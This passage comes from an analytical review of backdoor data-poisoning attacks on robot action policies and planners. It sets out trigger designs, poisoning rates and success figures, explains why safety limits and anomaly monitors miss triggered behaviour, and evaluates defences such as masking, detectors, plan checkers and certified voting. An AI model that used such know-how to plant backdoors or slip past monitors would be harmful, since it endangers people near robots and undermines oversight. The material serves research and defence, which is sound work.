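Zhou and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10%, which means adding about 55 demonstrations to a LIBERO suite. Each suite originally has 500, though developers often drop some before training. When the box was present, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of runs on average, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Neither model did worse on average at its proper tasks when the box was absent. An attacker who only contributes demonstrations can therefore redirect a robot reliably, if they can contribute enough of them.

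Both models failed their proper task in at least 97% of triggered runs, so the usual measure, task failure, would not have shown the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted the runs into three levels: the robot does nothing, tries the attacker's task without completing it, or completes it. OpenVLA tried the attacker's task but failed to complete it in 33–41% of runs, depending on the suite.

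Some of these failures occur because the object is hard to grasp. In further tests on OpenVLA, Zhou and colleagues used a packet of cookies, a mug or a knife as the trigger. The people recording the demonstrations found the knife the hardest to pick up. The policy completed the attacker's task in 62.3% of runs with the cookies but only 25.6% of runs with the knife. In another 59.0% of the knife runs, it tried to move the knife and failed.

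The attack also works better when the trigger is itself the robot's target. When the cookies were only a signal to put the usual object in a new place, success fell from 62.3% to 49.3%, and in 29.6% of runs the robot did nothing. In this version of the attack, a packet a tenth as wide still worked in 52.0% of runs. But with one exception, a policy trained with one size of packet did not respond properly to another. This makes a similar object less likely to activate the backdoor by chance, but it also requires the attacker to bring a packet of the right size.

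In BackdoorVLA (November 2025), the trigger is a physical object combined with an unusual word in the instruction, and the target is an action sequence picked at random from the benchmark. With 4% of the data poisoned, the robot carried out the target sequence in 58.4% of runs, averaged over three models. On the same benchmark, BadVLA made the robot fail in 98–100% of runs on average.

The attack's success rate varied widely between suites. It was 81.5% on the suite that varies the objects and 28.1% on the suite with long tasks. On the long tasks, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% increased the attack's success rate against OpenVLA from 7.8% to 49.4%. *AttackVLA* attributes the low success rate on long tasks to the small number of poisoned demonstrations, which cannot cover all the variation in that suite.

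The word alone was a better trigger than the object alone (66.7% success compared with 46.2%), and adding the object to the word lowered the success rate. This fits Bühler and Schutera's result with an odd word that appeared nowhere in the clean data.

BackdoorVLA uses ordinary training on mixed data, so in principle a contributor of demonstrations could carry out the attack. The published figures may somewhat overstate that contributor's success, because someone who only uploads data cannot choose when the developer stops training. Redirection weakened when training went on too long, and the researchers chose a stopping point for each model that balanced the attack's success against training cost.

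### Why rare poisoned examples are hard to learn from

At a poisoning rate of 1%, GoBA and BackdoorVLA mostly stopped redirecting the robot to a different task. Huang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues before them, attribute this to interference between clean and poisoned examples.

Training changes the policy's parameters in small steps. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. Each step uses the average gradient of a batch. Let ρ be the poisoned share, g_c the average clean gradient, g_p the average poisoned gradient and η the step size. One step then changes the loss on the poisoned examples by approximately

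−η [ ρ‖g_p‖² + (1 − ρ) g_p·g_c ]

The first term in the brackets is the effect of the poisoned examples, which always lowers their loss. The second is the effect of the clean examples. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, g_p·g_c is negative and the clean examples push the poisoned loss back up. This is likely in redirection, where scenes with and without the extra cup look nearly identical but require different actions.

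Huang and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the clean and poisoned gradients during ordinary mixed training at 1% poisoning, and it averaged −0.103. The conflict is mild, but there are 99 clean examples for every poisoned one. By the formula, the poisoned loss falls only if the poisoned gradient is at least 0.99 × 0.103 / 0.01, or about 10, times as long as the clean one. At 10% poisoning and the same angle, it needs to be only 0.93 times as long.

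The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats every step as average, but it suggests why GoBA could work well at 10% and poorly at 1%, and why the policy learns only part of the attacker's task. Early on, the policy gets the poisoned examples badly wrong, so their gradients are large and it makes progress on that task. As it improves, those gradients shrink and the clean examples increasingly cancel them out. Learning could then stall when the robot reaches for the cup but cannot reliably put it down.

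### Five poisoned demonstrations among 500

Huang and colleagues (November 2026) combined two ideas to overcome this. First, they used an object as the trigger and tuned its surface pattern, size and position by computer to draw the policy's attention. Second, they trained separate added parameters on the clean and poisoned demonstrations, so that the clean majority would not overwrite what the policy learned from the poison. They then merged both sets of parameters into one policy.

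In the LIBERO suite that varies the layout of objects, they replaced five of the 500 demonstrations, each from a different task. The tests covered all ten tasks, so the policy had to apply the attacker's behaviour to the other five without having seen a poisoned example of them. They repeated the experiment on four suites and four models, with 500 clean and 500 triggered runs for each combination. The table averages all 16. The figures for unpoisoned policies without the trigger come from published evaluations, whose test conditions may differ.

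| Training data and method | Proper task completed, no trigger | Proper task failed, trigger present | Attacker's task completed, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 91.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| GoBA, 1% poisoned | 82.5% | 80.2% | 13.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, 1% poisoned | 81.6% | 77.8% | 15.5% |
| Huang and colleagues' method, 1% poisoned | 87.4% | 93.4% | 78.2% |

Some of the failures in the table are not due to the attacks. The original OpenVLA, for example, failed in 32.3% of runs with the trigger object present, without poisoning.

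Failure rates alone understate the difference between the methods. In one combination, GoBA made the robot fail in 94.2% of runs and the new method in 96.2%, but the robot completed the attacker's task in 35.6% of those runs under GoBA and 79.4% under the new method. The new method also held up better on the suite with long tasks, where it redirected the robot in 68.6% of runs, compared with 8.1% for the better of the earlier attacks.

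The comparison is somewhat uneven. For OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues trained the earlier attacks from a general model for 50,000 steps, but started their own method from a policy they had already trained on clean data. Under GoBA, this model completed only 58.2% of its intended long tasks, compared with 94.5% for an unpoisoned policy, and a policy that performs so poorly on its intended tasks would also struggle with the attacker's. Unequal training cannot explain the whole gap, though, because on π0 GoBA and the new method had similar clean success rates, 89.8% and 91.1%, but redirection rates of 13.3% and 78.3%.

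### What the attacker has to control

The 78% figure applies only to an attacker who runs the fine-tuning. The 13–16% that the earlier attacks achieved with ordinary mixed training is a better guide to what someone could achieve by uploading five bad demonstrations to a public collection.

A further result makes the boundary less clear. Huang and colleagues tested separate updates and a tuned trigger individually on OpenVLA-OFT in one suite. Separate updates with an untuned trigger gave 20.4% redirection, a tuned trigger with ordinary shared updates gave 68.8%, and the two together gave 86.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the trigger, which the attacker can choose before fine-tuning starts.

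Tuning the trigger requires access to the policy's parameters, but many developers start from public models that anyone can download. Someone who contributes demonstrations might therefore gain some of the benefit of tuning. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attacker. They tuned the trigger and trained the policy themselves, and the run with shared updates may have kept other features of their training that a contributor could not impose. Chen and colleagues report targeted success above 80% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and state that a version of their method works through poisoned data alone. It is unknown how well an attacker who controls only the data could do at 1% with a carefully chosen trigger.

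Fine-tuning a downloaded policy on clean data may not remove a backdoor. After 5,000 more steps on clean data, Huang and colleagues' poisoned policy still completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of triggered runs, down from 86.4%. Its success rate without the trigger also fell by five percentage points, so part of the decline was probably a general loss of skill. *BadVLA* reports that a backdoor meant to disrupt the robot's task also stayed largely effective after fine-tuning on a different LIBERO suite.

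### Results on physical arms

On real robots, attacks again succeed more often at disrupting a task than at redirecting the robot to another one, though only a few experiments exist and their conditions differ. *State Backdoor* has the largest set, with five tasks and five models on the SO-101 arm. The robot failed in 90–98% of runs that began in the trigger position. The published results do not include an unpoisoned policy started from that position, so the unfamiliar start may account for some of these failures. The same study tried BadVLA on the arm and got failure rates of 54–76%, well below the nearly perfect results in simulation. It attributes the drop to changes in lighting and viewpoint that make visible triggers unreliable. This explanation is plausible, although BadVLA is a rival to the study's own method.

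*AttackVLA* tested BackdoorVLA on a Franka arm, using a variant of π0. The trigger was a blue cube together with the unusual word, and the attacker's tasks were to put a piece of fried chicken in a bin or on a plate. The robot completed the attacker's task in 50% of triggered runs and its proper task in 60% of clean runs. A simpler attack, meant only to open the gripper, worked in 20% of runs. Its trigger was the cube without the word, which may be why it succeeded less often than BackdoorVLA.

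Zhou and colleagues report simulation results for GoBA. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, illustrates the attack on a physical robot with an eggplant as the trigger. The arm pursues the attacker's goal instead of going for the object named in the instruction, which stays the same. This shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't establish how often the attack succeeds.

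Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on four tasks for a six-jointed arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task. The poisoned demonstrations were meant to make the robot ignore its instruction whenever an extra blue cup was on the table and put the cup on a white plate instead. With the cup present, the robot did this in 46 of 80 runs (57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47–68%) and failed the instructed task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task in 48 of 80 runs, compared with 50 of 80 for a policy trained on clean data, so a developer who tested it without the cup would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

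The poisoned robot was thus about as good at the attacker's task as at its own. Its general skill may have limited the attack, in which case a more capable robot would be easier to redirect. The results for individual tasks also suggest this. Redirection worked best, in 14 of 20 runs, when the instruction was to put a toy apple in a bowl and then move the bowl to a tray. Without the trigger, the robot completed that sequence, a harder job than putting one cup on a plate, in only six of 20 runs.

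## Two industrial arms and the removal of triggers at run time

Five altered demonstrations can make a factory robot drop the part it is carrying whenever a particular object lies nearby. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, a workshop paper from September 2026, reports this result for two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In the sorting task, the robot puts a grey screw in the left container and a black one in the right. In the boxing task, it collects items from a table and places them on a tray according to colour.

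The researchers altered five episodes at a poisoning rate of 10%, which implies about 50 episodes in total. Each altered episode shows an ordinary workshop object away from the parts and changes one segment of the movement. The researchers then trained the policy as usual. When the object was in view, the policy was supposed to drop the black screw, or some blue solder wire, while lifting it.

| Robot and task | Proper task completed, no trigger | Attack carried out, trigger present |
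|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| FANUC, boxing | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| xArm, boxing | 9/10 | 8/10 |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the differences between robots and tasks mean little. Across all robots and tasks, the attack worked in 36 of 40 runs (90%, 95% confidence interval roughly 77–96%). The paper gives no results for an unpoisoned policy, so readers can't tell whether the poison affected ordinary performance, or how often the extra object would disrupt a robot without poisoning. Still, a stray object at the edge of the picture seems unlikely to make a competent, unpoisoned policy let go of a part nine times out of ten.

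The text describes the attacks as sending parts to the wrong place, but the illustrated runs show the robot dropping them mid-lift. Dropping a part disrupts the task rather than redirecting it, so the policy only has to learn when to open the gripper. This probably explains why these attacks worked more often than the redirection attacks on physical arms, which succeeded only about half the time.

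### Why safety limits miss a dropped part

An industrial controller checks each movement against limits on joint position, speed, acceleration, torque and contact force. If a command exceeds a limit, the controller clips it, rejects it or stops the arm. These limits prevent an attacker from making the arm swing violently, but not from opening the gripper in mid-lift. The robot uses the same command, with the same speed and force, to release a screw correctly into a container. The command is wrong in mid-lift only because of where the screw is, which the limits don't cover.

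More elaborate filters calculate a set of safe states, such as those where the arm will not hit anything, and override any action that would take the arm out of that set. An engineer could add a rule against releasing a part unless it is above a container, but the filter would then have to track the parts and containers, and every task would need its own rules. Preventing the arm from inserting a battery the wrong way round, another example from the paper, would require a different rule.

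Other monitors learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when something deviates from it. The researchers point out that these monitors can miss a trigger that looks like it belongs in a workshop.

### Masking part of the image

The researchers compared two defences on the sorting task, with the trigger present in every run. One was fine-tuning the poisoned policy on clean data, at three settings labelled 2%, 4% and 8%. The policy failed to complete its task in all five runs at each setting, and it still carried out the attack in four runs at 2%, four at 4% and three at 8%.

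The other defence, input sanitisation, cleans each camera image before the policy receives it. It uses clean demonstrations to identify the objects that matter for the task and leaves those pixels unchanged. In the rest of the image, it masks any region with high attention weights, which are values in the policy's network that indicate how strongly each part of the image influences the result. With this defence, the robot completed all five runs.

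The defence's true success rate could be little better than half, because a defence that worked 55% of the time would still succeed in every run in about one of every 20 sets of five. The gap between five out of five and none out of five is still too large to put down to chance. The paper also counts one of the five successful protected runs as a completed attack, without explaining how a run can be both. Perhaps the robot dropped the screw and then picked it up again.

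The defence had little effect on the robot's speed. In ten minutes of continuous work with a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles with the defence and 31 without it. With a small computer designed for robots, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it, a drop of about 9%. Each figure comes from a single ten-minute trial.

The method assumes that the trigger lies away from the objects the robot handles. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could put it on one of those objects or on the arm, but reply that the arm's movements would often hide such a trigger from the camera. Masking would not help against a trigger word or the starting position that *State Backdoor* used as a trigger. The paper also reports no test with something new and harmless at the edge of the picture, such as a worker's hand, which the policy could not react to if the defence masked it.

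### Fine-tuning as a repair

Fine-tuning probably failed because clean demonstrations contain no trigger, so training on them does not penalise the policy's response to it. The poisoned policy also already copies clean demonstrations of the same task well, so its loss and gradients are small and training barely changes its parameters. Fine-tuning on different tasks changes the parameters more and may erase a backdoor by accident.

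In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in OpenVLA and then fine-tuned it on clean data from the four LIBERO suites. Afterwards, attack success averaged 7.8% for ordinary data poisoning, 31.7% for BadVLA and 95.3% for a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. These figures measure how far the trigger lowers the policy's success rate, with a deduction if the policy also does worse without the trigger. On a real Franka arm, the persistent backdoor scored 79.8% after fine-tuning and BadVLA scored 36.6%.

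The persistent backdoor requires an attacker who controls the base model before its release. Someone who only contributes demonstrations is closer to the 7.8% case, so fine-tuning on new tasks may be a reasonable remedy there. But that figure comes from one attack, which the team ran as a comparison for its own. The BadVLA result also conflicts with the tests in *BadVLA*, where the backdoor stayed largely effective after fine-tuning on another suite. Whether a backdoor survives probably depends on how much the fine-tuning changes the policy.

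A developer who has found the trigger can do better. *TMT* describes a repair in which a frozen copy of the poisoned policy, the teacher, supplies the correct actions. The researchers ran each task in two simulated scenes, one with the trigger and one without, and carried out the same actions in both. The teacher chose these actions from the scene without the trigger. A second copy, the student, then learned to minimise

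‖πₛ(o) − πₜ(o)‖² + ‖πₛ(õ) − πₜ(o)‖²

Here πₛ is the student, πₜ the teacher, o an observation without the trigger and õ the matching observation with it. The first term preserves the policy's normal skill, and the second replaces its response to the trigger with the normal action.

The repair raised the success rate with the trigger present from at most 0.4% to between 92% and 96% for three attacks. The success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The developer needs the trigger to produce the second set of observations, so the repair is useful mainly after an incident. If the attacker planted several triggers, removing one might leave the others working.

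### Filling in the masked region

A masked patch leaves a hole in the picture, which may itself confuse the policy. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, therefore replace it with a reconstruction of what the scene would look like without the trigger. A VLA model divides each image into small patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, b. From clean runs, the team estimated the average μ and the covariance Σ of these lists. The distance of a new patch from normal is then

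s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. The defence selects patches for which s exceeds a threshold and which also receive unusually strong attention in the later layers of the network. A second network redraws those patches from their surroundings, and the policy acts on the repaired image.

The team tested this on real robots with two VLA models and four tasks, including grasping a can and shaking hands. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. Over 30 runs per task, removing the trigger cut attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%. Task success when no trigger was present fell by at most one run in 30. When the team blanked the suspicious patches instead of redrawing them, a combined score for clean performance and resistance to attack fell from 87.5 to 68.3 out of 100.

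Stopping the attack did not always restore the task. With one of the two models, the robot completed its proper task in 74% of triggered runs and carried out the attack in about 8%. In the remaining 18% or so, it apparently did neither. The conditions also favoured the defence, since a large checkerboard is easy to find and the poisoning rate was 30%. More attacks succeeded when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fitted the scene.

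*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, checks whether a suspicious region actually causes the abnormal response. The system calculates an anomaly score from the model's uncertainty about each patch at each layer, and sets the threshold using clean runs. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system tries covering small regions of up to 16 patches, about 6% of the image. It fills in a region only if covering it brings the score back to normal. If no region qualifies, the system enters a fail-safe state.

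In simulation, the system detected BadVLA in 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean ones. With the trigger present, it raised the success rate from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the suite. Compressing the images or adding random noise, two common defences for image classifiers, had no effect on the attack. On a physical arm with neither trigger nor defence, the poisoned policy completed 17 of 30 runs on one task and 28 of 30 on another. With the trigger, it completed only one of 30 on each task. Adding the defence raised those results to 15 and 24.

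The low false-alarm rate depends on having enough clean data to set the threshold. In a separate small test, false alarms fell from 17% with five clean samples to 2.5% with 40.

### Detecting an attack that looks like normal work

BadVLA is comparatively easy to detect because it works by making the image features abnormal. In GoBA, the robot competently picks up and moves the wrong object. *TMT* (October 2026) compares detectors on both attacks and on DropVLA, which makes the gripper open too early, much as happened on the industrial arms. The researchers fitted each detector to clean runs of three LIBERO tasks and tested it on other tasks.

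| Attack | *TMT*: attacks detected | *TMT*: false alarms | *TrustVLA*: attacks detected | *TrustVLA*: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Fu and colleagues' method did almost as badly on GoBA even when it had clean runs of every task, detecting 18.6% of attacks with 22.2% false alarms. Unfamiliar tasks therefore cannot be the main problem. The method looks for a particular disturbance inside the model that BadVLA causes but GoBA seems not to. The comparison comes from a competing team that made its own adaptation of the method, but the team's result for BadVLA agrees with the original one.

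The *TMT* detector consists of two networks trained on clean runs. One learns what the policy's inputs normally look like. The other learns how each layer of the policy normally changes its input, and its prediction error rises when a layer behaves differently. The detector raises an alarm if either network's error exceeds its threshold.

On unfamiliar tasks, nearly all the detections of GoBA and DropVLA came from the second network. It monitors one pair of neighbouring layers, which the system selects after it flags a triggered run on a familiar task as suspicious. The first network alone caught 95.4% of GoBA runs when it had clean examples of every task, but only 0.6% of those on unfamiliar tasks. The 83.4% in the table therefore applies to a system that has already caught the backdoor once. If the first attack came during an unfamiliar task, the detector would probably miss it.

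A false-alarm rate of 8.6% would be troublesome in a factory. The sorting robot runs 32 cycles every ten minutes, so it would raise about 16 false alarms an hour. If the trigger appeared in one run out of 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The delay between the trigger's appearance and the first alarm also matters. For GoBA, it averaged 0.3 policy queries, which is early enough to stop the robot before it finishes moving the wrong object. For DropVLA, it averaged 5.7 queries, by which time the robot may have let go of what it was holding.

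The researchers also tested the detector on a physical arm running a version of π0.5 poisoned with GoBA. The detector caught every triggered run on two unfamiliar tasks and raised no false alarms. A much simpler monitor that used only the robot's state did equally well, so this may have been an easy test.

### Attacks on robots that write a plan first

In some robots, a language model turns a request such as "make coffee" into a written list of steps, and separate software carries out each step. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoning can plant a backdoor in such a planner without altering the language model. Each robot has a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts a shared model to the robot's work. The attacker either supplies the soft prompt's training data or interferes with its training.

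In most experiments, the team used two trigger words and added each to 10% of the training examples. Across seven language models, the planners produced 97–100% of the intended harmful steps when a trigger was present, and almost none otherwise. In a demonstration, the team asked a real arm to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The planner wrote a list of steps that began with putting the apple on a cutting board and ended with cutting a hand. The team used a toy hand.

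The experiments also provide evidence on whether a backdoor responds to one strange word or to any strange word, which Bühler and Schutera's experiment left open. When the team picked ten triggers by hand, words that the planner had never seen in training set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of cases. Choosing the triggers with an optimisation method reduced this to 2.5%, but that method requires access to the model. A contributor without that access might plant a backdoor that users set off by accident.

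### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Several of the same researchers built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which a second, trusted language model checks the plan. The system first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the surroundings. The model then checks one step at a time, using the earlier steps and the current state of each object. If it classifies the step as harmless, another call to the model updates the state. Otherwise, the robot stops.

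Keeping track of the state matters because several steps can together cause harm even when each looks harmless on its own. In one example, the robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away. The judge can detect the harm only if it has tracked what is in the box.

To test the system, the team inserted 91 hand-written harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. For three of the six judges, the table compares judging the whole plan at once with the step-by-step method. Precision is the share of rejected plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge rejected.

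| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

For these three models, checking plans step by step caught no more harmful plans than reading the whole plan, and it raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged turning on a light after a different one had been switched off, which is unnecessary, and throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful, though neither is dangerous. If half the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply that it rejected about 43% of harmless plans when checking step by step and 7% when reading the whole plan.

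The other three judges caught only 51–79% of the harmful plans when they read the whole plan, and the step-by-step method improved this substantially, including in the hardest cases. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might need less help. Altaweel and colleagues did not test the system on plans from the poisoned planner. A plan that openly ends with cutting a hand would probably be easy to reject, but an attacker could choose a subtler one.

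A plan is easier to check than motor commands because it names its objects and actions in words, so a language model can apply general knowledge about medicine or bleach. A motor command is a list of joint positions, and a checker has to work out how they will affect the objects in the scene. The judge also has more time to check a plan, because it can finish before the robot moves. A motor-level monitor must keep up with the policy, and *TMT* left two detectors out of its physical test because they were too slow.

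But a plan checker can only find harm that appears in the plan. On the FANUC arm, the plan to put the black screw in the right container would be correct, but the robot drops the screw while carrying out the plan. Many VLA models write no plan at all. A motor-level monitor can miss harm that does appear in the plan, because a clean policy carrying out a harmful plan step by step may receive only normal images and instructions.

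## Screening demonstrations and certifying policies before deployment

Masking part of the camera image, as on the industrial arms, protects a robot only while it runs. Before deployment, a developer can also remove harmful demonstrations from the dataset or train the policy so that a few bad demonstrations cannot change it much. Methods that rank demonstrations have improved policies on real robots, but there seem to be no published tests of the two main ones described here against deliberate poisoning. The training methods have proven guarantees against poisoning, but all their published results come from simulations.

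### Estimating the effect of one demonstration

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. For a training example z and a quantity f that the developer cares about, such as the error on a test image, the formula is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on the example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is small where the rest of the data strongly constrains them. Multiplying by ∇f converts that change into a change in f. To estimate the effect of removing the example from a dataset of n examples, the developer divides the influence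 by n and reverses the sign.

In the example of the gripper above the mug, a single 40 mm error among 21 demonstrations moved the gripper 1.90 mm to the side. With squared error, H is 2, and the gradient of the corrupted demonstration's loss is 2 × (1.90 − 40) = −76.2. If f is the sideways movement, its gradient is 1 and the influence is 38.1. Removing the demonstration should therefore change the movement by −38.1/21, or −1.81 mm, compared with a true change of −1.90 mm. For large networks, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

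### Ranking demonstrations by the robot's success

Because small errors compound, a demonstration's effect on the training loss is a poor guide to its effect on the robot. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore estimated how much each demonstration changes the robot's chance of completing its task:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it 25 to 100 times, and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
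3. Use an influence function to estimate how much each demonstration raised the probability of each action in these runs.
4. Add up the results for each demonstration, counting actions from successful runs as positive and actions from failed runs as negative.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals.

They tested this on three simulated tasks with 300 human demonstrations each, and the amount of data they could remove varied widely. For lifting an object, about 15% of the dataset was enough for the best performance. In another task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. In a two-armed transport task, a policy trained on less than a third of the data, selected by a variant of the method that also penalises erratic demonstrations, beat a published policy ten times as large.

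Each test on a real Franka arm had 25 runs. In one task, two thirds of the demonstrations slid a recycling bin into place and the rest lifted it. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy trained on all the data slid the bin in every run and failed, while policies trained on the selected data succeeded in 84–88% of runs.

In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf sideways or upwards, depending on whether another book lay on top. Sideways pulls appeared more often in front of a white background, so the policy often pulled sideways when it saw white, and the upper book fell. CUPID filtered out half of the demonstrations, which made the dataset more balanced, and success rose from 44% to 84%. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, even with only 25 runs per policy.

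Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, which is a burden for large models. However, data that CUPID selected using small diffusion policies also improved the VLA model π0. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the same approach to compute scores for π0 directly.

### Comparing demonstrations with trusted ones

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, scored demonstrations without running the robot. Like density-ratio weighting, their method needs a small set of trusted demonstrations, but it compares gradients rather than recordings. Each training pair's score is the cosine of the angle between its gradient and that of the most similar trusted pair. A score of 1 means both pairs would push the policy's parameters in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The method averages these scores over each demonstration and keeps the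 demonstrations with the highest averages.

In a simulated task with a drinks can, the dataset contained 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations. The method used ten trusted demonstrations for comparison and kept half of the dataset, and 99.4% of what it kept came from successful demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of runs, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method.

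In a banana-grasping task on a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues started with 100 demonstrations, 40 of them failures, and kept 60. The resulting policy succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method. Only 83.6% of the kept data came from successful demonstrations, so about ten of the 40 failures got through. If the method missed poisoned episodes at the same rate and a dataset contained three, it would catch all three only about 43% of the time. The team also chose to keep 60 because that was the number of successful demonstrations, but a developer who suspects poisoning would not know how many episodes are bad.

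### Why a backdoor may pass both screens

Agia et al. and Lee et al. designed their methods to find careless or unhelpful demonstrations, not backdoors. CUPID ranks demonstrations by their effect on test runs, which normally contain no trigger. Success without the trigger word stayed near 50% after Bühler and Schutera added three poisoned episodes. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of those episodes' effect on ordinary success would therefore be close to zero, a better score than a clumsy demonstration would get.

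Removing a lot of data might eliminate poisoned episodes by accident. If three poisoned episodes rank no differently from clean ones, keeping a third of the dataset has a 30% chance of removing all three, and keeping 15% has a 61% chance. One remaining episode can still do harm, as Bühler and Schutera's experiment showed. Clean-label poison could be even harder to remove. Kalra and colleagues' poisoned frames contain a red square but show competent driving, so CUPID might rate them as helpful.

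Quality over Quantity would probably give a low score to an episode where the arm freezes, because no trusted demonstration teaches similar behavior. But a simple check for motionless video would be enough to catch Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, since each repeats a single camera frame for 15 seconds.

Redirection is harder to screen out. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the dataset showed a robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack and a packet of gum, while the trusted demonstrations showed a banana. The method kept the 40 most useful of the 80 demonstrations, and the resulting policy moved the banana in 93.3% of runs. This is what a developer wants from honest data, but it means that skilful demonstrations with a different object can score well, and a redirection attack consists of such demonstrations.

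Attackers can also leave most of a demonstration intact, as in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, so averaging scores over the whole demonstration hides much of the difference. If normal steps score 0.8 and the altered tenth scores 0.1, the average falls only to 0.73. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attack study, likewise concludes that developers need defences beyond simple outlier detection.

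Influence scores may be more useful after an incident. In the bookshelf task, the white background worked much like a trigger, and CUPID found the demonstrations responsible because the background was present in the failed runs. In an example from *TMT*, an eggplant triggers the robot to pick up a knife instead of the carrot it should put in a pot. An investigator with recordings of such runs could rank the training demonstrations by how much they raised the probability of those movements, and the poisoned ones should appear near the top.

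CUPID does not need any successful runs for this, as the bin task showed. Lee and colleagues also improved a cabinet-opening policy using five successful runs and 15 failed ones, which served as examples of what to avoid. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation by CUPID's first author, presents CUPID as a tool for diagnosis as well as data selection. Neither team tried to trace a deliberate backdoor.

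### Certification by majority vote

A certified defence limits the harm from bad demonstrations without having to find them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, developed one for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded runs and the rewards earned in them. Instead of copying every recorded action, the policy learns to choose those that lead to high rewards. The method has three steps:

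1. Assign each recorded run, or trajectory, to one of u groups by a rule that depends only on that trajectory.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In every situation, let the policies vote and carry out the action with the most votes. Settle ties by a fixed order of the actions.

Under the rule in step 1, adding a trajectory never moves any other trajectory to a different group. For the Atari games, Wu and colleagues based the rule on the sum of all pixel values. An attacker who knows the rule can send each poisoned trajectory to a different group, and the proof allows for this.

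A poisoned trajectory can change only the policy trained on its group. In the worst case, that policy switches its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading action has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of changes the vote can tolerate is

K = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the leading action comes before the runner-up in the tie order, and 1 if it comes after.

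Suppose 50 policies vote on whether to close the gripper or keep it open, and closing wins 35 to 15. If closing comes first in the tie order, K is 10, because ten switched votes produce a 25–25 tie, which closing still wins. If closing comes second, it loses that tie, so K is 9.

Adding or deleting a trajectory counts as one change, but replacing one counts as two, because the old trajectory and the new one may belong to different groups. A certificate for ten changes therefore covers ten added trajectories or five replaced ones. Bühler and Schutera added three episodes, which count as three changes, while Huang and colleagues replaced five demonstrations, which count as ten. Kalra and colleagues' data-only attack can patch a few frames in every episode, which changes every trajectory and exceeds any such limit.

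The certificate guarantees that the action is the same as it would have been without the poison, but that action may still be wrong. Wu and colleagues evaluated it in environments without triggers, but the counting argument holds for any image. If poisoned episodes teach three of the 50 policies to react to a red square, the other 47 can outvote them if they mostly agree.

Wu and colleagues also calculated a minimum total reward by following every sequence of actions that a limited attacker could cause. This works only if the same action always has the same result. The number of sequences grows so quickly that they examined only the first 400 steps of the game Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout.

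### The price of splitting the data

Each policy learns from only a fraction of the data. This lowered scores only slightly in Freeway, a road-crossing game, because splitting 121,892 trajectories into 50 groups still leaves about 2,400 per policy. The voting policies averaged 10.95, compared with 12.00 for a single policy trained on everything. In a driving simulator, the scores were practically equal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, voting reduced the average from 98 to 60, although the single policy's scores varied widely between runs.

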